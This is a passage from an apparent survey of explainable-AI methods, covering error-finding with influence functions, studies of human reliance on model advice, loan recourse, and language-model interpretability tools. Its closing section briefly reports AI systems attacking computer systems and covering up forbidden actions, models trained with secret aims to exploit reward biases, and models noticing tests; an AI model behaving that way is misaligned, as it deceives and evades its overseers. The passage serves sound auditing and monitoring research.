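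| Telling runways from streets | 48.9 → 83.2 | 95.0 → 92.8 |
| Classifying skin lesions | 71.0 → 76.4 | 78.3 → 78.8 |

The runway classifier had relied on aeroplanes, and the repair improved it greatly. The improvement on COCO was small, but the gap in detection rates between photographs with and without the spurious object shrank by 14%. The repaired COCO model also did better on two other datasets that show objects in unusual settings, by 2.4 points on one and 0.4 on the other. The skin-lesion result is less certain because there were too few photographs of malignant lesions with stickers, and the researchers had to use edited ones in the test.

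The skin-lesion photographs lacked the object outlines that SPIRE normally needs, so the researchers used a simple image-processing program to mark the stickers. In another test, they repaired the racket classifier using only labels for whether a photograph contained a person. These versions need less data but, unlike the full COCO search, they work only if someone already knows that stickers or people are the problem.

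### Faults in the training data

Influence functions have worked better than attribution for finding wrong labels. Developers usually calculate each training example's influence on its own loss, called its self-influence. A mislabelled example contradicts similar examples, so the model has to adjust specifically to fit it, and its self-influence tends to be large. Developers then check the labels of the examples with the highest self-influence first.

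For example, the earlier model predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 6, which is 3, so the gradients for the three examples are 2, 1 and −3. With a curvature of 1, the size of each self-influence is the square of the gradient, which gives 4, 1 and 9. The 6 ranks highest, so the developer would check it first.

In 2017, Koh and Liang proposed using influence functions to detect errors in datasets. Bae and colleagues later tested the idea on handwritten digits, giving random labels to a tenth of the training images. They found over 80% of the mislabelled images by checking the fifth of the data with the highest scores. Checking a random fifth would have found about 20%. The scores came from the quantity that influence functions actually estimate in a neural network, and the influence functions closely matched it.

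Newer methods have improved on this only modestly. *f-INE* (2025) mislabelled 20% of a digit dataset and compared four ways of estimating influence. Its own method found 3.8% more of the errors than influence functions on average, 13.9% more than TRAK, and about as many as TracIn, an older method that tracks how examples affect one another during training.

A simple alternative is to sort the examples by their loss. In the model of the mean, the losses are 2, 0.5 and 4.5, which gives the same order as self-influence. The rankings can differ in larger models, because self-influence also accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) favors self-influence for this theoretical reason. Sorting by loss takes very little computation, so a developer may as well try it first.

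These tests count the errors near the top of a list and don't involve people, but that matters less here than for saliency maps, because the developer only has to decide whether an image matches its label. Deleting the top examples automatically would be riskier, since rare but correct examples can also have high self-influence.

Sometimes an algorithm can safely act on the scores because success can be measured directly. *CUPID* (2025) used influence functions to choose which demonstrations a robot should learn from. Orgad and colleagues report that this method identified demonstrations that made the robot worse and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. Nobody had to interpret the scores, because the robot's performance showed whether the selection had worked.

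### Which faults have a tested method

| Fault | Best-supported approach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Sort training examples by self-influence and check the top ones | Most of the evidence comes from digits with planted errors |
| Harmful robot demonstrations | Select demonstrations with influence functions | Needs a reliable measure of the robot's performance |
| A suspected spurious signal | Add or remove the signal and count changed predictions | Needs a realistic way to edit the input |
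| An unsuspected spurious object | Repeat that count for every pair of labelled objects | Misses anything without a label |
| An unsuspected tag, stripe or blur | None that worked for people | Explanations can contain clues that people don't see |
| Badly filled missing values | SHAP or GAM charts | Many data scientists miss the fault or misread the chart |
| Reset weights or unfamiliar inputs | Check the predictions | Needs someone who can recognise a wrong answer |

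Using sample importance to find wrong labels has the strongest support of any pairing of method type and debugging task. Support for attribution, which the tennis-racket team chose, is much weaker.

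## What is known about uses other than debugging?

Researchers can test debugging methods on planted faults. Some of the taxonomy's other uses are harder to test because success depends on what a person does after seeing the explanation. These include deciding when to rely on a model, getting a refusal reversed, and learning from a model that is better than any human.

### Deciding when to rely on a model

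In one target use case, a doctor or loan officer makes the final decision and needs to accept a model's recommendation when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. None of the taxonomy's eight technical objectives matches this use, because they all concern how a model behaves, not whether its answer is correct. Researchers mostly offer local feature attribution, hoping people will notice when the model has relied on the wrong features.

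Explanations made people more accurate in some early experiments, but when Bansal, Wu and colleagues re-examined those experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), they found that the model alone would have been more accurate still. (This is Gagan Bansal, not Hase's co-author.) In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model's help 74.6%, and the model by itself 87.0%.

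A formula shows why such gains are weak evidence. When there are only two possible answers,

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the model's accuracy, a is how often people accept its correct recommendations, and r is how often they reject its wrong ones. Suppose the model is right 84% of the time, and explanations make people accept 5 percentage points more of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 5 = 3.4 points, although nobody has become better at spotting mistakes.

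Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Of those who passed a screening test, some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words in the reviews, while for the logic questions it was a short argument written by an expert.

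On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the model alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%. Adding highlights to explain the predicted answer gave 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations also brought no significant improvement over showing confidence on the other two tasks.

The explanations did change people's decisions. On beer reviews and logic questions, highlighting the evidence for the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

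Confidence was a strong alternative because it helped predict the model's mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the model made seven of its eight errors on the 25 reviews where it was least confident. Someone who accepted every answer in the confident half would get 24 of those 25 right. If they judged the other half on their own with 82% accuracy, they would score 89% overall, about what the real teams achieved on beer reviews. This estimate is generous, since people may also find the low-confidence reviews harder. Bansal and colleagues had to correct the confidence scores first, because the raw scores were a poor guide to how often the model was right.

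One display highlighted the evidence for both answers when the model's confidence was low, instead of only the evidence for the predicted answer. People then agreed with the model less often in these cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation improves accuracy only if the person can work out the right answer. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found highlights chosen by an expert useful, compared with 38% for automatic highlights, but the expert's highlights did not significantly improve accuracy either.

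Few participants seem to have used the explanations as researchers hoped. Bansal and colleagues analysed about 400 participants' descriptions of how they used the model. Only 17 mentioned checking its reasoning against the explanation, while 29 used the highlights to read faster. The display may have discouraged checking, because people saw the model's answer before they formed their own. The participants were not specialists, so the results may not hold for doctors reading scans.

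### What the later studies add up to

The most useful later summary is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pools the results of 33 studies from 27 articles on tasks with right and wrong answers. It reports effects on people's accuracy in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
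| Advice with an explanation, against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 points, an effect of 0.09 would be roughly half a percentage point. Even that may be too high, because the weakest studies reported the largest gains. Haag also pooled advice with and without a confidence score, so the average does not show how much explanations add once people can see the model's confidence. Cau and Spano compared local and global explanations in two later experiments, on loan approval and job screening, and found that the AI's confidence was the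 strongest predictor.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Attribution had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, with wide overlaps. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task, as Chen and colleagues would also expect. But the meta-analysis did not measure fit, so the result is equally consistent with explanations adding little to most decisions.

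One exception is *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), in which 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal and performed better when given explanations. These people had no medical training, so the explanations may have helped them understand the report itself, which would be a real benefit but a different one from knowing when to doubt the model.

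### More trust is not the same as accurate trust

Companies often offer explanations to increase trust, and on average people trust explainable systems slightly more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in trust.

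The correlation doesn't show whether people trusted the right systems. An explanation that persuaded everyone to trust a bad model would raise the correlation as much as one that persuaded them to trust a good model. Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a preliminary review of 229 texts, also found that researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, but measure reliance by what people do.

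In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who trusted the model more were better at switching to its answer when it was right and they were wrong, but worse at keeping their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so trust did not make a significant difference to accuracy. Participants who scored higher on an objective test of how well they understood the features did make better decisions, which suggests that researchers should test understanding instead of asking about trust.

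*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, counted 11 that reported clinicians' trust in an AI system was in line with its competence. In one of these, the researchers deliberately made some recommendations wrong, and clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. But 3 of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

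To learn whether explanations help people judge when to trust a model, researchers need more experiments of this kind, with specialists, planted errors, and a comparison group that sees only a well-calibrated confidence score. Without that group, they can't tell whether an explanation adds anything to the score.

### Recourse after a refusal

A refused loan applicant wants to know what to change so that the bank approves the next application. This target use case nearly matches the technical objective of a local counterfactual, which is to find the smallest change that gives a desired prediction. Anyone with access to the model can enter the changed application and see whether it passes.

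The fit is not perfect, because the cheapest change may be one that the applicant can't make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) addressed this in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They define a set A(x) of actions open to a person with features x, and solve

min over a in A(x): cost(a; x), subject to the model approving x + a

The set of permitted changes can exclude any change to a person's age, for example, or allow their level of education only to rise. For linear models, an algorithm can either find the easiest permitted change that would get an applicant approved or prove that none exists. A lender can therefore also count the refused applicants who have no permitted change that would get them approved.

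In the loan formula, the right advice depends on which actions are permitted. The advice from an ordinary counterfactual would be to pay off $2,900 of debt, but no repayment from savings alone will bring approval. If the applicant can also earn more, the plan that takes the least new money is to earn an extra $2,500, add $2,500 from savings and pay off $5,000 of debt, which brings the score to exactly 4.5.

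Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) identified further problems with such advice in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The advice assumes that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world. But someone who raises their income by changing jobs also resets their years with the same employer, which may count against them. The usual formulas compare the difficulty of changes by how widely each feature varies in the data, which is a poor guide to how hard a change is for a particular person. The advice also doesn't account for effects on the rest of the applicant's life. For example, spending savings to reduce debt may improve their chances of getting a loan but leave them unable to repair their car.

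A further assumption is that the model will stay the same. Suppose the bank retrains its model while the applicant is paying off debt, and the 4 in the formula becomes 3.9. An applicant who has paid off $2,900 now scores about 4.2, and the bank refuses again because they needed to pay off $5,000. Paying off $10,000 would have satisfied both versions of the model, but that is more than three times the original amount.

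Counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to retraining because the smallest change that would alter the decision usually takes the applicant only just over the threshold. Researchers can build in a safety margin, but the applicant must then make a larger change. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would protect the applicant without any new method.

These arguments and calculations show that a counterfactual can identify a change the current model would accept, but not that applicants will follow the advice or get a loan. To find out, researchers could give refused applicants different kinds of explanation, then count how many apply again and succeed. They should also check whether those applicants repay their loans, since a change that improves someone's score may not make them a safer borrower.

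### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives some people a right to an explanation, but not to recourse. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

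Under this wording, a bank could apparently comply by describing the main reasons for a refusal, without telling the applicant what to change. Applicants could mistake feature attribution scores for advice, although the method may seem the natural choice for describing those reasons.

Under the Act, Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, those rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

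### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

When a model is better than any human, people may want to learn from it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess study with this purpose. The goal was for grandmasters to study examples of an idea, then find AlphaZero's move in new positions involving the same idea. Orgad and colleagues cite the study as an example of interpretability with a concrete, tested use.

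None of the taxonomy's clusters fits this well. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside the network, whereas the taxonomy's explanations consist of input features or training examples. They represented each concept as a vector v, a list of weights on the network's internal activations, and found it in several steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move.
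2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search had chosen and some worse sequences that it had rejected. They then looked for a vector with few nonzero weights that gave the chosen sequence a higher score than the rejected ones at every step.
3. They tested whether the concept could be taught to a machine. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
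4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

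| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% after. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four afterward.

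Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the changes they report imply it is at least 0.3. With the larger error, the gain would still be statistically significant in an ordinary test, but by a much smaller margin.

The cause of the gain is less clear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. They think the latter is less likely, since grandmasters routinely search for unobvious ideas. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have settled the question. The researchers made that comparison only for the machine student, which learned faster from examples of the concept than from random positions.

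Grandmasters already study the games and recommendations of chess programs, so this control group would also show whether finding concepts adds anything to what they do now. The test also measured only the players' agreement with AlphaZero on a few puzzles, not whether they remembered the ideas later or won more games.

### Why recourse is the easiest case

The technical objective of counterfactuals is nearly the same as their use case, recourse, so a bank can confirm most of the link between the two by running its own model. The objective doesn't cover whether applicants can follow the advice and get the loan, and that remains uncertain.

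People deciding whether to rely on a model's answer need to know whether it is right. Making an explanation more faithful won't provide this information, because even a perfectly faithful explanation can describe how the model reached a wrong answer. A method that works for one use also may not work for another. Counterfactuals suit recourse almost by definition, but on average they had no measurable benefit for people deciding whether to accept advice.

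The chess study falls between the two. No existing objective matched the use, but AlphaZero is so much stronger than its students that its moves could be treated as the correct answers. Schut and colleagues could therefore mark every puzzle automatically and discard most concepts before taking up the grandmasters' time. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis has no correct answer to check it against, at least until the patient's condition becomes clear.

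## Where do methods for language models fit in such a taxonomy?

Many methods for large language models, like the one in the chess study, don't fit any of the eight clusters. The 2021 taxonomy has no cluster for explanations that consist of parts of the model, or for methods that change those parts. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 methods for explaining language models. Only 6 of them are feature attribution methods, and 14 need access to the model's internals.

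### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It starts with a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates these lists layer by layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + attention(xₗ) + feedforward(xₗ + attention(xₗ))

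where xₗ holds the lists at layer l. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They differ for every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Because each block adds its output to a running total, researchers can read, remove or replace one block's contribution.

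### Old clusters that carry over

Feature attribution needs little change once tokens replace pixels. But researchers have to decide which output to score, because a language model produces a whole text instead of one prediction. Scoring the probability of "Portland" can give different results from scoring how much more likely "Portland" is than "Seattle".

Some researchers have used attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, as ready-made importance scores, but these weights leave out the rest of the computation. Masking words can produce prompts unlike any real text, a weakness it shares with Kernel SHAP.

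A counterfactual prompt is the original prompt with a small change of wording that changes the model's answer, such as replacing "she" with "he" in a job application. Researchers must decide what counts as small, since a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Methods for tracing the influence of training data can also be applied to language models, but with more difficulty. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. The simplest finds training documents whose activations resemble those of the output, which identifies related text but doesn't show that the text affected the output. Influence functions are meant to estimate that effect, but their assumptions rarely hold for language models. Outsiders often can't use any of these methods because developers keep the training data secret.

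### Probes

A probe predicts a property of the text from a list of activations z:

predicted probabilities = softmax(Wz)

To build a probe for false statements, researchers run the language model on statements labelled true or false, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe's weights to predict the labels from those activations. They leave the language model unchanged. Softmax turns the probe's scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

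The technical objective of probing is to find out whether a property can be read from a model's activations. Researchers must choose the layer, the token position, the labelled examples and the complexity of the probe. The usual proxy metric is accuracy on new examples. A good test also trains the probe on arbitrary labels, because a probe that can learn those may be learning the task itself instead of reading the property from the activations.

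A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property being probed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this as an example of a mismatch between measurement and claim, in which researchers measure whether a concept can be read from a network's activations, then report that the network computes with it.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, researchers have to name the property beforehand. With a sparse autoencoder, they can look for concepts without labels. This is a second, small network that rewrites an activation x as a much longer list a, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

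a = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = aW₂ + b₂

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises errors in x̂, the rebuilt version of the activation x, and the second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in a. Each row of W₂ is a direction that researchers hope corresponds to one concept. They call these directions features, although they are not input features.

The technical objective is to find a few directions from a fixed dictionary that add up to the activation. Researchers choose the layer, the penalty λ and the size of the dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Proxy metrics include the reconstruction error, the number of directions used and how well the language model still works when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x.

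Good scores don't guarantee that the directions are the ones the model uses. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is exactly 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single concept over the two, whether or not the model uses it.

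A person or another model then has to name each direction, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. None of the proxy metrics change if the name is wrong.

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Using neurons also requires no extra training, so the question of which unit of explanation is right is still open.

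### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching tests what an activation does by copying it from one run of the model into another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment on the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle:

1. Researchers run the model on a prompt about the Space Needle and record its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. They add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle" and run it again, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
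3. They repeat the noisy run many times. Each time, they restore one recorded activation and measure how much of the probability returns.

If the probability is 0.9 at first, 0.1 with noise and 0.6 after restoring one activation, that activation has an effect of 0.5. In the real experiment, two places had the largest effects. Early feed-forward blocks seemed to retrieve the fact at the landmark's name, and later attention blocks carried it to the end of the prompt.

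The technical objective is to measure how much one activation accounts for the difference between two runs. Researchers choose the two runs, the activation and the output to score. The proxy metric is the share of the lost probability that is recovered. In a variant called ablation, researchers replace an activation with zero or an average and see what the model can no longer do.

Negative results from these interventions are weaker evidence about cause than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they call the interventions definitive. If two parts of the model can each produce the answer, removing either one may change nothing, just as an applicant with both a guarantor and savings would keep the loan after losing one. Even a positive result applies only to the chosen pair of runs.

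Circuit discovery extends patching from single activations to the connections between components. Its technical objective is a small set of connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. The proxy metric, also called faithfulness, is how well the model still performs when researchers disable every other connection.

Testing connections one at a time takes too long in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effect of the connection from u to v:

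effect ≈ (u's output in the normal run − u's output in the altered run) × slope of the score with respect to v's input

For single numbers, if u's output differs by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimate is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate every connection. But the estimates extrapolate from a slope and can be wrong, as in the loan example, where advice based on a slope of −2 still led to a refusal. Researchers therefore use the estimates to shortlist connections, then patch the top ones to confirm their effects. In mid-2025, Lee and colleagues found that most circuit studies were still about simple grammar or arithmetic.

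### Steering and model editing

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a vector v to its activations:

x → x + αv

Researchers commonly obtain v by averaging the activations on texts that show a trait, such as honesty, and subtracting the average on texts that show the opposite. The objective is to find a change in activations that moves the output towards the trait. Researchers choose the two sets of texts, the layer and the strength α, and measure how much the trait changes and what else changes with it.

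Model editing makes a lasting change to a selected part of the weights. In Zhang and colleagues' general formula, the edit minimises

error on the desired behaviour + λ × change in everything else

Researchers choose which weights an edit may change, the examples of each kind and the balance λ. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends comparing behaviour before and after an edit, checking that the effect is local and lasting, and recording damage to unrelated abilities. For example, after an edit about the Space Needle, the model should give the new answer to rephrased questions but should not start saying that other landmarks are in Seattle.

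Neither method outputs an explanation, so a taxonomy of explanations has to list them separately, perhaps as repairs. They can still help test an explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. The model changed "Ms." to "Mr." in its description and changed its answer from yes to no on whether the patient was at risk of depression. A probe could not give evidence this strong that the model's representation of gender affected its clinical answer.

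### Turning activations into words

The logit lens is the simplest way to put an activation into words. Researchers apply the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer's activation, as if it came from the last layer, and read off the highest-scoring tokens. This method assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, an assumption that is least accurate for the early layers.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens corrects for this. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, it uses the slope of the final activations with respect to the activations at layer l:

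J = average of ∂(final activation at token t′) / ∂(activation at layer l, token t)

tokens = softmax(W · norm(Jx))

The average covers a thousand prompts, every token t in them, and every token t′ from t onwards. W is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The slope for one prompt would mix the activation's general tendency to produce a word with how the model uses the activation in that prompt. Averaging is meant to isolate the general tendency.

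The technical objective is therefore to list the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, across typical contexts. The researchers chose the layer and the prompts, and usually limited lists of active concepts to 25. In one demonstration, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" was the top word at several layers, although the sentence didn't contain that word or mention the fruit.

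They also checked the readings by changing activations. When the model had chosen soccer as its sport, they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby". A reading that passes this kind of test has stronger support than one that only seems plausible.

The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens on two small, old models. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey traced part of the lens's noise to averaging all token positions equally. Their J++ lens fits a separate average to each group of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce poor readings.

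Other tools, such as activation oracles, produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. They train it on cases where the original text supplies the right answer, so the training covers only things they already know how to check.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding. The proxy metric is

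1 − (average squared rebuilding error / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

so 0 means the description was no help and 1 means perfect rebuilding. The researchers choose the layer and the training text. They also begin by training both models on ordinary summaries, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense.

A description can score highly and still contain false statements. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, it might name a king whom the passage never mentions, perhaps because a wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the second model rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them with other methods.

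### Where written reasoning belongs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text without access to the activations, so it belongs with the model's outputs. Reading it deserves its own cluster because it has a different technical objective from the other methods. It shows which steps the model puts into words, and these may not be the steps that determined the answer.

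The reasoning is also an input, since the model uses its earlier tokens to generate later ones. Researchers can therefore alter it like any other part of the prompt. If they change a step and the answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. This test doesn't work on explanations that a model writes after answering, because they come too late to affect the answer.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve, which makes methods that read activations more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

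### Two recent arrangements

Zhang and colleagues organise more than 200 papers around a procedure in which researchers locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, then steer them to improve the model. They describe six kinds of locating method, including patching, probes and the logit lens, and three kinds of steering, a term they also apply to editing. The improvements are in alignment, capability and efficiency. They treat sparse autoencoder features as objects of study, like neurons and attention heads, rather than as a method.

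This arrangement suits an engineer who has access to a model and wants to change it. Zhang and colleagues compare the methods by the compute and access they require and by the strength of their causal evidence, so the engineer can find a method that takes little compute for screening and a stronger one for confirmation. But none of their six groups of locating methods traces behaviour to training examples, so the engineer could miss a problem in the data.

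Lee and colleagues arrange nearly 70 works by stage of the model's workflow: training, input tokens, inference and generation. They connect these stages with false statements, harmful outputs (including those users obtain by evading safeguards), bias and leaks of private data. Someone with one of these safety problems can look up which stages researchers have studied and what repairs they have tried. For example, input attribution leads to methods that direct the model to relevant tokens, and studies of activations lead to steering and editing. The training stage has no matching repair, because work on removing harmful examples and retraining had mostly involved small models.

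In their surveys, Zhang and colleagues rate the causal evidence from probes as weak, whereas Lee and colleagues present probes as a successful way to detect false statements and attempts to evade safeguards. These views are compatible because a developer needs to know what causes a behaviour to decide which part of the model to edit, but can build an alarm from any signal that reliably accompanies it.

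Both surveys come closer than the 2021 taxonomy to connecting methods with uses, but most of the connections they draw show only that researchers have tried a method for a use. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they make no quantitative comparisons. A reader can find candidate methods for a use in either survey, but cannot learn which one works best.

### One false fact and four questions

Suppose a user pastes a travel article into a chat and asks where the Space Needle is, and the model answers "Portland" with a probability of 0.9. Each method helps answer a different question about this mistake.

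| Method | Question | Repair it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | Which words in the prompt made "Portland" more likely? | Remove or correct the misleading passage, or direct the model to a better one |
| Training-data influence | Which training documents made "Portland" more likely? | Correct the documents and train again |
| Activation patching | Which activations carry the mistake to the answer? | Edit the weights that produce them |
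| Probe | Do the activations contain a sign that the answer is false? | Flag the answer, withhold it or check it against a source |

The easiest check is to ask the model again without the article. If the probability of "Portland" falls to 0.1, the article caused the error, and token attribution can help find the passage responsible. Editing the model's knowledge of the Space Needle would then be a mistake, because the model answers correctly without the article.

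If the probability stays at 0.9, the article isn't needed to produce the error, and the training documents are more worth examining. The highest-ranked ones may include a page that wrongly places the Space Needle in Portland, but they may also include accurate pages about Portland that only made the word more common. A developer has to read them before deleting anything, and even then might find it easier to add correct documents than to retrain the model from scratch.

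The two situations also require different patching experiments. When the article causes the error, researchers can copy activations from a run without it and see which ones restore "Seattle". When the model always outputs "Portland", they have no correct run to copy from. They can instead add noise to the landmark's name and find which activations restore the wrong answer. This shows where the false association acts, but they still need to test whether an edit there corrects it.

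A probe is useful if the model gives a wrong answer but has some internal sign that the answer is false. The developer can then catch the error without knowing its cause, but the model will keep making it. If the probe gives no warning, the sign may be absent, or the probe may have failed on an unfamiliar kind of statement. Lee and colleagues note that probes often generalise poorly from one task or dataset to another.

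A misleading sentence in the prompt, a bad training document and a particular feed-forward block could all have contributed to the same wrong answer, so identifying one doesn't replace identifying the others. The best method depends on whether the person can change the prompt, the training data, the weights or only what happens to the answer afterwards, so a circuit is of little use to someone who can only change the prompt.

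### Uses now in demand

Two leading laboratories have moved towards uses they can state in advance. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific problems on which it could measure its progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, prompted partly by incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Four uses stand out, and each must be defined more narrowly before anyone can test a method on it.

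Monitoring means catching bad behaviour as it happens, including behaviour that the model's written reasoning doesn't mention. A target use case could be detecting a certain kind of deception in a stream of conversations with no more than a fixed number of false alarms. Probes fit this use because they produce a score quickly. Having a person interpret a circuit for every conversation would be far too slow.

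In a root-cause investigation, developers have seen a bad behaviour and want to know what caused it. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated from the model's activations suggested that it had treated the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The investigation therefore needed two types of explanation, a hypothesis about the model from the descriptions and a cause from the training data.

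Auditing for hidden aims is harder because the auditor doesn't know what to look for, as with the unsuspected hospital tags. Researchers can measure how well an audit works by training a model to have a secret aim and checking whether an auditor finds it. In one such model, which had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that scored its answers, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the lens will probably be useful but limited in audits, for example as a source of hypotheses.

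Some audit questions, such as whether a model internally registers that it is being tested, have no known answers to check a method against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their method gave a positive result more often on test conversations than on real ones, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. They found both patterns, which supports using the method to compare sets of conversations more than relying on its result for any single one.

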